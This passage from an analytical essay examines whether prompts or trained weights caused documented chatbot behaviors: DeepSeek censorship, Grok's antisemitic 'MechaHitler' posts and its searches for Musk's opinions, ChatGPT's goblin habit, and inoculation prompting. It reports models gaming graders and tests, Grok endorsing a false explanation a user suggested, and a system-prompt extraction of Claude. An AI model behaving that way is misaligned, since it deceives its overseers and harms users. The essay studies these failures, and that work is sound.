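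The larger studies also measured different things. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked 145 questions about Chinese politics in 100 separate conversations per model. DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time in Chinese, and OpenAI's GPT-4o never did, but the study did not separate the effects of filters from those of the weights. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation scored how far answers agreed with misleading Communist Party narratives. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives the results for DeepSeek's V3.1 as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2% to 3% for American models, and attributes the pattern to the model because the weights ran locally. NIST, the center's parent agency, later used an expanded set of questions and put an updated R1 at about 26%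 in Chinese. A model can refuse often and still score low for agreement with party narratives, so these figures do not contradict those of Naseh and colleagues.

### How the suppression got into the weights

A model trained on Chinese web pages could pick up official positions without anyone at the developer intending it, since censors have removed much of the opposing material. Pan and Xu tested this by asking the same questions in English. Refusals fell, but the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much larger than the gap between languages. The gap between models also narrowed on less sensitive subjects, so a general difference in quality is an unlikely explanation. Pan and Xu think companies restricted the answers to comply with Chinese regulations, though they caution that their comparison cannot prove it.

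The difference between R1 and V3 also suggests that the most likely source of the censorship is the training after pretraining, when developers choose the example answers and the reward signal. DeepSeek built both on the same pretrained model, so web text from pretraining cannot easily explain why R1 censored so much more than V3. Part of the gap is an artifact, because Naseh and colleagues had chosen questions that R1 censored, and they ran V3 on Microsoft's cloud. But R1 also censored nearly everything in the balanced set, which they had not chosen this way. R1's tendency to skip its reasoning and give a stock reply also fits later training as the source, because the small model that Naseh and colleagues trained on such replies began to skip its reasoning on unrelated science questions too.

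Developers can also remove refusals from a model's weights without removing its slanted answers. Outside developers have released versions of DeepSeek's models that they altered to stop refusing. Colville, Yang and colleagues report in *Guided Intelligence* that these versions answered the sensitive questions but still framed their answers in line with party policy.

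## Grok's posts on X and xAI's explanations, 2025

In May 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began publishing the system prompts for its chatbot Grok but kept the weights of its current models private. DeepSeek, by contrast, had published R1's weights but not the filter on its website. Users of X, the social network Musk also owns, can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply. Between May and July, those replies caused two scandals, and a third followed when users questioned the newly released Grok 4 directly.

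xAI blamed an employee's edit for the first, old code for the second, and the way its new model reasoned about itself for the third. The evidence supports part of each explanation. But xAI's statement that the second cause was "independent of the underlying language model" is misleading, because a prompt can affect a reply only through the model that reads it.

### "White genocide" in May

On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about other subjects, including baseball. It seemed normal again the next day. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*, xAI said that an employee had bypassed its code review and modified the chatbot without authorization. The company did not name the employee or say what the change was, but it promised measures to stop staff from editing the system prompt without permission.

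The prompt is a likely cause because the change happened so quickly. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that it is hard to make a language model spread one person's ideology quickly, but editing the system prompt could do it. xAI could also have switched to another model snapshot and back, but it would first have had to train a model with this fixation.

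There is much less evidence that the edit was unauthorized, which only xAI's records could establish. A similar case in February was easier to check because users could read the instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, confirmed the instruction, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, and said that Musk was not involved. Users still had to take Babuschkin's word about who had approved it.

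xAI also blamed the May edit for a reply in which Grok doubted that the Nazis had killed six million Jews. An instruction about South Africa would not obviously have that effect. The edit may have been broader than xAI suggested, or the company may have used one cause to explain two separate faults. Without the wording, nobody outside can tell. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested a method for detecting politically slanted prompts and noted that they could not include this one because xAI had never released it.

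### The "MechaHitler" posts

On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly", and on July 8 Grok praised Hitler in replies to users on X. Maginative (2025) describes an exchange about an account named Cindy Steinberg that had celebrated the deaths of white children in floods in Texas. When a user asked Grok to identify the person in a screenshot, it gave the name and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say." When another user asked which historical figure could best deal with "anti-white hate", it replied, "Adolf Hitler, no question." It also called itself MechaHitler, after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. xAI turned off Grok's text replies that afternoon.

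xAI published its explanation on July 12. In the passage that iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes, the company blamed "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot". This code was part of the scaffolding. According to the fuller statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update took effect at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and added a set of instructions that xAI had stopped using. It was active for 16 hours.

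The company wrote that it had run "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the harmful lines. An ablation removes one part of a system to see what changes, so it is a kind of swap test. xAI blamed three instructions:

- one describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct";
- one telling it to "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its reply;
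- one telling it to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging" and avoid repeating the original post.

This explanation was much more detailed than the one in May. It included the wording and the times, but not how many replies xAI had generated in its experiments or how often they were offensive with and without each line. xAI also did not explain why the update had brought the old instructions back.

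Neumann and colleagues later attributed the July posts to "unauthorized changes", but that was xAI's explanation for the May posts. In July, xAI had lost control of which instructions its software sent to the model. The company called the change unintended and did not accuse anyone of breaking its rules.

Two observations support xAI's account of the timing. *MechaHitler*, a video reconstruction by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that the update took effect in California at 8 a.m. Polish time. That morning Grok answered Polish users' political questions with obscene insults, though it had replied neutrally the day before. In *No, Grok, No*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted that by all reports only the public bot had gone wrong, while people who used Grok privately got ordinary answers. If both versions used the same weights, something outside the weights must have contributed.

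However, xAI's July 12 explanation covers only what Grok posted after the update took effect. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* reports that Grok had already repeated antisemitic stereotypes about Hollywood over the holiday weekend. In a thread that Mowshowitz reproduces, a user asked whether "a particular group" was putting subversive themes into films, and Grok answered that Jewish executives dominated the major studios. The question was leading and the reply was milder than Grok's July 8 posts, but Grok posted it before the old instructions became active.

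### How other people's posts could shape a reply

The three instructions are riskier in a bot that reads strangers' posts, though they look fairly mild. An instruction to match the thread's tone gives anyone who posts there some control over the reply.

Suppose a user jokes about Jewish surnames and tags Grok. A reply that continues the joke would match the tone and keep the conversation "engaging". That reply then becomes part of the thread, so when the next user asks what Grok meant, the model's input includes its own antisemitic remark as part of the tone it should match. xAI described something similar when it wrote that the instructions had reinforced users' leanings, "including any hate speech in the same X thread".

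Retrieval could have carried the effect from one thread to another. 80,000 Hours suggests that if Grok was searching for trending posts, it would have found people sharing its remarks about Hitler, which could have reinforced the persona. Grok's exact retrieval process is not public, but some evidence suggests that it read recent posts from other threads. Mowshowitz quotes a user called Pliny the Liberator, whom Grok tagged in an unrelated thread while mentioning a trick Pliny had played on it earlier that day.

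Grok's inconsistency also suggests that the surrounding text influenced its posts. According to 80,000 Hours, Grok praised Hitler when a user baited it, then called him a genocidal monster when asked to follow up. A model with a fixed sympathy for Hitler would probably have been more consistent.

But copying the tone of other users does not explain all of Grok's replies. Engadget reported that some contained Nazi references without any prompting, and the historian Angus Johnston, in an article carried by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, rejects the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok. The Steinberg post was hostile to white children, but the quoted part contained nothing antisemitic. Matching its tone could make a reply aggressive, but the joke about the surname must have come from another source, such as a different post or the model's training.

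A screenshot alone is not enough to tell which of these sources produced a reply. Mowshowitz warns that a message to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a reply that looks spontaneous may be following them. Tay's users had misled people more simply, by cropping out the "repeat after me" command.

### Was the cause independent of the model?

xAI and Musk gave several explanations within five days. PC Gamer reported that Musk, after first describing Grok as too eager to please, blamed a fault in the system prompt. The full sequence was less consistent than the July 12 statement alone suggests.

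| Date in July | Speaker | Explanation | Part it points to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | xAI | It would block hate speech before Grok posted, and improve training where needed | Filter and weights | Mowshowitz |
| 9 | Musk | Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" | Unclear | Engadget |
| Soon afterward | Musk | "A system prompt regression" let people manipulate Grok | Prompt | PC Gamer |
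| 12 | xAI | An update added old instructions | Scaffolding and prompt | iHeart, Engadget |
| 12 | Musk | Hours of work on the prompt had failed because of "garbage" in the foundation model | Weights | Maginative |

Musk's post about the foundation model, the general model that comes out of pretraining, seems to contradict xAI's statement of the same day. But xAI may have meant only that it had not changed the weights on the night of July 7, while Musk was discussing the broader problem of keeping Grok from being too "woke" for his taste without turning it into another MechaHitler. His post does not establish what started the outbreak, though he did concede that the weights limited what xAI could achieve with a prompt.

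The weights determine how a model responds to its prompt, so a stronger reading of xAI's statement, that the model had nothing to do with the posts, cannot be right. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, made a related point in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). He said that models do not "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still only predicting the next word. Because of differences in training, the same permission to offend people might make one model blunter and lead another to praise Hitler.

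Several commentators doubted that a prompt could have caused this behavior in a well-trained model. Willison quoted Ian Bicking's objection that a "system prompt tweak" cannot push other models into Nazism. Mowshowitz was "very confident" that adding the suspected line to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar. Both opinions are informed, but neither was backed by a test. Both predate xAI's July 12 statement and refer to a different line, an instruction in the published prompt about "politically incorrect" claims.

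The effect of a prompt can depend heavily on the model's weights. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that sometimes identified themselves as Hitler after fine-tuning. They did so in 31% of cases with no system prompt, in 69% with the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", and in none with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Someone who saw only the increase might have blamed the word "funny", but the instruction had this effect because of the fine-tuning. There is no evidence that xAI trained Grok on comparable data.

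### Tests that could separate prompt from model

Three swap tests would show how much the instructions and the weights each contributed. Each test would use the July 8 threads and the same retrieved posts.

| What the tester changes | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| Remove the three instructions | If the offensive replies stop, the instructions were necessary |
| Keep the instructions but use another company's model | If only Grok gives such replies, its weights matter |
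| Keep the instructions but use a Grok snapshot from before July 4 | If the older snapshot behaves well, recent training or a change of model contributed |

xAI's ablations appear to have been a version of the first test. The company has not reported doing the other two. Without them, its experiments can show which instructions set off the behavior but not why Grok was so susceptible to them.

The test with an older snapshot matters because xAI may have changed the model on X that weekend. Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* describes a theory from Wyatt Walls, who tests language models. Before the worst posts, Grok had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as though it were Musk. Walls took this as a hint that the bot was already running Grok 4, which xAI had not yet announced. 80,000 Hours called the evidence for a quiet launch "decent". If Walls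 was right, the public and private versions of Grok may have had different weights, and comparing them would give weaker evidence about the prompt's effect.

Read also mentions speculation that xAI had trained Grok on replies to Musk's request for "divisive facts". Such training could explain both the weekend posts and the reaction to the old instructions, but Read points out that retraining is expensive, and nobody has produced direct evidence that it happened.

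No one outside xAI seems to have published a rerun of the three instructions. For a time, outsiders could have tried to approximate one by giving Grok 3 the quoted lines and the surviving threads. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes conversations with Grok 3 from as late as February 2026, but notes that researchers can no longer query the model. Even when Grok 3 was available, outsiders would not have had the posts that the bot retrieved, and they could not have been sure they were querying the same snapshot the bot had used.

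### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on the night of July 9, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine. According to Gizmodo, the screen displayed "Considering Elon Musk's views", and Grok consulted 29 of his posts and 35 web pages before answering "Israel". Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reported getting the same behavior on the first attempt.

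Users could gather some useful evidence by varying the question. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that a question about the best type of mango did not lead to a search for Musk's posts. When a user replaced "Who do you" with "Who should one", Grok gave a longer answer that drew on a range of sources. Requests for Grok's own view on a political subject therefore seemed to trigger the searches.

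The published prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk. Willison's best guess was that the model "knew" xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI, and so it often treated his opinions as a guide to its own. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quoted a line from Grok's reasoning that was consistent with this guess: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered."

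The prompt may still have contributed. It included an instruction to look for sources representing "all parties and stakeholders" on controversial subjects, and Read notes that, in its reasoning, Grok sometimes treated Musk as one of its stakeholders. Deleting "stakeholders" from the prompt and repeating the question would have been a simple way to test this.

On July 15, xAI gave an explanation much like Willison's. According to the company's statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), Grok 4 reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said. 80,000 Hours is therefore wrong to say that xAI never officially explained the behavior.

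In the same statement, xAI described a second problem. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the internet and found the MechaHitler meme. People had discussed the July 8 posts so widely that a search could return the name even without the old instructions.

xAI responded by editing the prompt. It told Grok to rely on its "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of xAI, Musk or earlier versions of Grok. It also told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity. But The Decoder found a comment in the prompt file saying that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Here xAI acknowledged that the written instructions were a patch for behavior that came from the learned part.

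This is the best supported of xAI's three explanations. Several people reproduced the searches, the interface displayed them, and the published prompt contained no instruction to make them. The searches are stronger evidence than the reasons Grok wrote, because a search for Musk's posts is an action and the reasons are more text from the model. How training produced the habit remains unknown. Grok may have inferred a connection between itself and Musk from things people had written, or xAI may have rewarded answers that agreed with him.

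### Why Grok's own explanations are weak evidence

People often asked Grok why it was misbehaving, and two of its answers sounded like disclosures from inside xAI. In May it replied that its prompt included an instruction to accept "white genocide" in South Africa as real. In July, according to *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”*, it wrote that "Elon's recent tweaks just dialed down the woke filters".

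A model can sometimes reproduce its system prompt accurately because the prompt is in its input. In February, Grok's output included the instruction about Musk and Trump, and Babuschkin confirmed that it was real. But a model cannot look up its training data, its previous prompts or the code that assembled its input. It can still generate a plausible answer about them, and on X it may be able to draw on other users' theories. The May reply might have been an accurate quotation or an invention that fitted the behavior. xAI could have shown which it was by publishing the edit.

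A leading question makes the problem worse. Willison relayed a report from a user of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, who asked for its system prompt and got a message saying that Grok was unable to show it. The user asked whether the prompt contained explicit instructions not to reveal it, and Grok answered, "Yes." Willison later added that the cause might be a display bug, because the web page apparently failed to show some of the markup in the prompt. If so, Grok had agreed to a false explanation that the user suggested.

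Apologies in Grok's name are also hard to interpret, since the model writes most of the @grok account's posts but staff sometimes use the account too. Maginative judged that the July 12 apology came from xAI and not from the model. Engadget reported that when the bot returned, it wrote to a user that old code had made it "an unwitting echo for extremist posts". This statement does not independently confirm xAI's explanation, because the company had already published that explanation from the same account.

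The tone of an apology may just reflect what a user requested. *No, Grok can’t really “apologize” for posting non-consensual sexual images* describes a later case in which a user asked Grok for "a defiant non-apology" and Grok wrote a post that dismissed complaints about an image and signed off "Unapologetically, Grok". The post was evidence that Grok could follow that request, but not of what xAI thought or what had gone wrong.

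### What the published prompts made checkable

xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts after the May incident, and it put them on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and record each change. The record let outsiders follow the company's response in July. Neumann and colleagues show that xAI deleted the instruction not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims on July 9 and added a similar permission on July 12. On July 15 it removed a line saying "You never parrot the crap from context", which looks like a short-lived attempt to stop Grok from copying other users.

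The first popular theory was that the "politically incorrect" instruction caused the posts. Willison named it on July 10 as one of two likely causes, because it was among the suspicious lines that were public. xAI restored a similar instruction within days, and no comparable outbreak followed that month, so the instruction was probably not enough to cause the posts by itself. It may still have contributed on July 8, since xAI had changed other parts of the system before restoring the similar wording.

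The repository was much less useful for checking xAI's own explanation. Willison found that the line xAI blamed, about offending people, was not in the published history. Other parts of the old instructions, including a description of Grok as "extremely skeptical", did match prompts that xAI had released in May. That makes it more believable that the instructions were a genuine earlier version, but it does not show who wrote the blamed line or when xAI had last used it.

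xAI was also uploading the prompts by hand, so the repository contained what staff had chosen to post, which was not necessarily what the bot was reading. Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it went into use. That would help with ordinary edits. To catch an accident like the one on July 7, xAI would have to record the complete text that reached the model, after all the scaffolding had added its instructions.

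Outsiders can detect some unannounced changes without seeing the prompt. Kröger and Barkett ask a chatbot the same questions many times on two occasions, convert each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare the averages of the two batches. To see whether the difference could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffle the replies between the batches and recalculate the difference. If the real batches differ more than almost all the shuffled ones, they count it as a change.

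The researchers tested the method on Grok 4, using its published prompt and a version they had rewritten to favor a conservative Christian worldview. The method detected all 37 changes and raised no false alarms in 13 comparisons where the prompt stayed the same. This is a good result, but it comes from one rewritten prompt. The method can also flag a change as minor as a typing error, and a change in the replies does not show whether the developer edited the prompt or replaced the model.

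Published prompts cannot explain changes in the weights. The Decoder noted after the July apology that xAI still disclosed little about its training data or methods. A year later, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* found a large difference between two versions of Grok in test conversations about abortion. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the first question, while Grok 4.3 did so for 34% of users who presented themselves as strongly liberal. The audit could not determine whether xAI had intended the change or it was a side effect of other training decisions.

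## ChatGPT's goblins and the Nerdy personality, 2025–2026

Successive versions of GPT-5 used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on April 29, 2026, traced the habit to Nerdy, a persona that ChatGPT users could select, and to a reward signal meant to teach models to play it.

The habit was mostly harmless, but OpenAI investigated it more thoroughly, at least in public, than most developers have investigated worse behavior. OpenAI named the reward it considered responsible, whereas xAI never explained how training had led Grok 4 to search for Musk's opinions. The case also shows that a written persona can affect a model that never receives it as a prompt.

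### A cluster in one persona

OpenAI first noticed the pattern in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in a check of verbal tics. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" 52%. OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so "goblin" may still have been rare. The company was not alarmed, and it acknowledged that the habit might have begun earlier.

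The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users of the Nerdy persona. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3% of mentions, so Nerdy responses had, on average, about 78 times as many mentions each as other responses.

OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. This argument is persuasive, but the comparison is correlational because users chose the persona themselves. People who play fantasy games may be more likely to select Nerdy and to ask about goblins. This is unlikely to explain a 78-fold difference, but ruling it out would require giving the model the same questions with and without the persona.

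Nerdy's system prompt instructed the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to undercut pretension with playful language. The parts that OpenAI published describe this style but do not mention goblins or any other creature, and the model added the goblins itself.

### The reward for playing Nerdy

OpenAI next looked at how it had trained models to follow persona instructions. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because, in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it scored outputs with creature words higher.

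Comparing outputs from the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks both lead to mentions of goblins and earn high scores. But the 76.2% measures how many datasets showed the tendency, not how strong it was in each, and OpenAI did not say how many datasets it audited. The smallest number that gives this percentage is 21, with 16 showing the tendency. If the reward did not favor goblins and the datasets were independent, 16 or more of the 21 would show it a little over 1% of the time, so even an audit this small would be reasonable evidence that the reward favored goblins.

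It is less clear whether the reward favored the word "goblin" itself or the playfulness of answers containing it, which were probably more playful in other ways too. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in otherwise identical answers and scoring them again, but its post reports no such test. The distinction makes little difference in training, because a model can learn to use a word that merely tends to appear in high-scoring answers.

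The reward also cannot explain why the model mentioned goblins in particular. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already produces at least occasionally, so some outputs must have contained goblins before the reward could favor them. OpenAI does not explain where those first goblins came from.

### From the persona to the rest of ChatGPT

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but a third of the goblin mentions appeared in other responses. To see whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

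The use of "goblin" can rise by the same proportion with and without the persona prompt, even if the word is much more common with the prompt. For example, its rate could double from 0.8% to 1.6% with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.02% without it. This pattern is plausible because a language model gives every possible next word a score, and the word's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. If training adds the same amount to the score of "goblin" with and without the persona, it multiplies both probabilities by about the same factor, as long as the word remains rare.

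OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from Nerdy training to the model's general behavior. The parallel rise supports this, but something else in the same training run could have raised both rates. Training the model twice, with and without the Nerdy reward, and comparing the results would settle the question, but OpenAI does not report having done so.

The company also described how the habit could have grown from one stage of training to the next. People wrote a persona and designed a reward to encourage it. The reward gave high scores to playful outputs, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. OpenAI then fine-tuned on outputs from its models. By imitating the examples that contained goblins, the model could learn the habit even if the Nerdy prompt wasn't attached to them.

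When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI would have had to trace the examples to their source to show that they came from Nerdy training, and train a comparable model without them to show that they made the habit worse.

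### GPT-5.5 and the limits of removing a prompt

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. If the earlier percentages still held and former Nerdy users began getting ordinary responses, total mentions should have fallen by about two-thirds. If the model's weights stayed the same, retiring the persona was close to a swap test, and the drop indicates that the persona had brought out most of that model's goblin mentions.

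GPT-5.5 launched without Nerdy, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI had begun training it before finding the cause. An investigator who saw only the drop in March might have concluded that deleting the persona had solved the problem.

Removing a prompt shows what the prompt adds to the behavior of one snapshot, but it does not undo anything the same text did to the weights during training. To remove all of Nerdy's influence from GPT-5.5, OpenAI would have had to retrain it without the reward or any examples the reward had shaped. The comparison between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is less clean than the one before and after March, because the whole model changed, but GPT-5.5 did not have the Nerdy persona, so the persona's prompt cannot have caused its goblins.

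### The rule against goblins in Codex

OpenAI employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. It was too late to change the training, so the company added a line to the model's instructions. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the line was in a file that OpenAI had posted on GitHub. It told the model not to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

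The rule hid the habit from anyone who saw only Codex's answers, because a model told not to mention goblins can look the same as one with no tendency to mention them. But it revealed the habit to people who read the file. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School. The day before OpenAI's post, Mollick wrote that system prompts are usually as short as possible, so the model would presumably "mention goblins a lot" without the line. He was right, but he could infer this only because OpenAI had published the prompt. A company that used GPT-5.5 with its own prompt would have got the habit without the rule.

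OpenAI's post includes a command that starts Codex without the lines of its instructions that mention goblins. Any Codex user can therefore run a swap test, keeping the weights the same and changing only those lines of the prompt. The test would not completely isolate the effect of the weights, because Gizmodo's excerpt of the instructions also includes one to match the model's tone to its personality, which could encourage whimsical language.

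### How strong OpenAI's evidence is

OpenAI says that training produced behavior nobody wanted, and wrote that it had "unknowingly" given high rewards to creature metaphors. As expected if this is true, the metaphors persisted without the Nerdy persona and were rarer in earlier models. But the steps in OpenAI's explanation rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Step | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
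|---|---|---|
| Goblins increased with GPT-5.1 | Counts before and after launch | Correlational |
| Nerdy brought them out | Share of mentions, then a drop when OpenAI removed the persona | Correlational, then close to an experiment |
| The reward favored them | Scores for outputs from the same task | Matched comparison |
| The habit spread beyond Nerdy | Parallel rise during training | Correlational |
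| Reused outputs reinforced it | Creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data | Consistent with the claim, but with no comparison |

Outsiders can read the Codex instruction and run the command, but they cannot check the rest of OpenAI's account because the company did not release the reward, the audited datasets, the training snapshots or the fine-tuning data with its post. OpenAI had little obvious reason to invent an embarrassing mistake in its own training. However, admitting to goblins carries little risk, and a developer might be less forthcoming about a reward that had taught a model something dangerous.

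### A controlled goblin experiment

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since tested part of the explanation in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, using open models small enough to retrain many times. They fine-tuned the models on answers that always mentioned a goblin. In one training example, the answer to a question about the time in Perth included the phrase "the ancient wisdom of the goblins". They placed the same system prompt before every example in a training run, then tested the model with that prompt and with others that did not ask for goblins.

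In one part of the study, they trained some models under a particular prompt, some with no system prompt, and some first without a system prompt and then with one. The results are averages over three training prompts.

| Goblin training | Mentions under the training prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With the prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
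| First with no system prompt, then with the prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training only with the prompt left the habit almost entirely confined to that prompt. After the earlier training, training with the prompt raised mentions under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. A habit learned in a persona therefore does not necessarily spread, but it can spread readily if the model has already learned some of it without the persona. OpenAI's reuse of model outputs could have provided that earlier training if the examples did not include the Nerdy prompt.

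The experiment differed from what happened at OpenAI because it trained a model to imitate examples instead of using a reward, and every example contained a goblin. It still shows that the order of training matters, which an investigator could not discover from the final prompt and weights alone.

Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behavior under all prompts. They measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its state with no system prompt. The farther a prompt moved it, the more a habit learned under that prompt tended to stay confined to it, with a correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. When they trained a model under "You are a helpful assistant", which is close to the default, goblins appeared in 39.4% of answers under other prompts. Adding a penalty for changing the model's answers with no system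 prompt reduced this to 4.5%, while the habit remained under the training prompt.

### Training a prompt into the weights

OpenAI moved a persona's style into the model's weights by accident, but developers have long done this deliberately. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) described one such method, called context distillation. Two of the researchers, who worked at Anthropic, wrote a 4,600-word prompt made of 14 fictional conversations with a helpful assistant. Placing this prompt before each conversation made the model behave much more like a helpful assistant.

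To get the same effect without the prompt, they trained a second model to copy the first. Call the prompt C and any text that might follow it X. The original model, having read C, assigns a probability P(X|C) to each continuation. The training adjusts the new model's probabilities, Q(X), to make this quantity as small as possible:

D(P(X|C) ‖ Q(X))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. The new model is never given C, but it learns to continue text as though C were there. Deleting the prompt would then change nothing, because the model no longer uses it, and a log of the conversation would not contain it.

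The written text can also have effects that its authors did not spell out. The 14 conversations never show the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet Askell and colleagues observed that models given the prompt often avoided harmful behavior.

### Claude's character document

In late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss recovered a much longer text of this kind from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. He was trying to extract the system prompt when the model printed part of a "soul overview". Willison (2025) reports in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* that the full text described Claude's values and character and ran to about 14,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Weiss generated the response ten times and found only one difference, a missing parenthesis.

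An invented document would probably have varied more, so the repetition suggested that the text was real. It did not show whether the model was reading the document in a hidden prompt or had memorized it in training, as models sometimes do with passages that appear often enough. Anthropic's Amanda Askell, first author on the context distillation paper, confirmed that the company had trained Claude on the document, including in supervised learning, where a model imitates examples. She added that the recovered versions "aren't always completely accurate".

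Anthropic published a later version, which it calls a constitution, on January 21, 2026. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reported its length as over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times that of the published system prompt for Opus 4.5. Anyone who studied only that prompt would have missed most of what Anthropic had written about how the model should behave.

In its announcement, Anthropic says that it uses the constitution at several stages of training. Claude helps turn the document into training data by writing conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, composing replies that fit its values, and ranking possible replies. Later models can then learn from this output, as with the goblins, so a trait could come from the document, from the earlier model's reading of it, or from both.

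Anthropic argues that publication helps people tell intended behavior from unintended behavior. This helps in judging a claim of lost control, because a developer cannot easily call a behavior unintended if it asked for that behavior in its own document. But the text did not necessarily cause the behavior that matches it, since models trained on other material may also be polite and honest. Anthropic also warns readers of a "gap between intention and reality".

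### Inoculation prompting

A prompt used in training can also keep a behavior out of a model's ordinary answers. In 2025 two groups described a technique called inoculation prompting, in which developers add a prompt asking for an unwanted behavior during training and remove it afterward.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

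Their explanation is that the prompt makes the Spanish less surprising. This kind of training raises the score of the correct next word in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave it. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01, this factor is 0.99. If the prompt raises the probability to 0.9, the factor is only 0.1, so training does less to make the model use Spanish in general. Consistent with this, Tan and colleagues found that prompts that did not describe the unwanted trait worked poorly.

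In a separate paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used the technique on code that cheated by passing only the visible test. When the training prompts explicitly asked for cheating, the models later cheated less than models trained on the same code without that request. The method is sensitive to wording. In an experiment on flattery, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made it much less effective. It was also unreliable when Zhao and colleagues tried it in reinforcement learning. With no system prompt, inoculated models exploited the grader in 23% of answers, against 42% after ordinary training, and the results varied widely between runs.

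*Conditional misalignment* shows what can remain in the weights by testing the GPT-4.1 models that sometimes gave their name as Hitler. The researchers trained them on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. They then repeated the training with an inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and asked the new models for their names.

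| System prompt during the test | Said "Hitler", ordinary training | Said "Hitler", inoculated training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | Almost never |
| "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" | 0% | Nearly 100% |
| "When roleplaying, be funny!" | 69% | 0% to 90%, depending on the training run |

The inoculated column omits one of the ten models, in which inoculation failed. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought back the Hitler persona at a substantial rate. Fewer instructions triggered the persona after training with a different inoculation prompt, so these numbers are examples of what can happen rather than typical rates.

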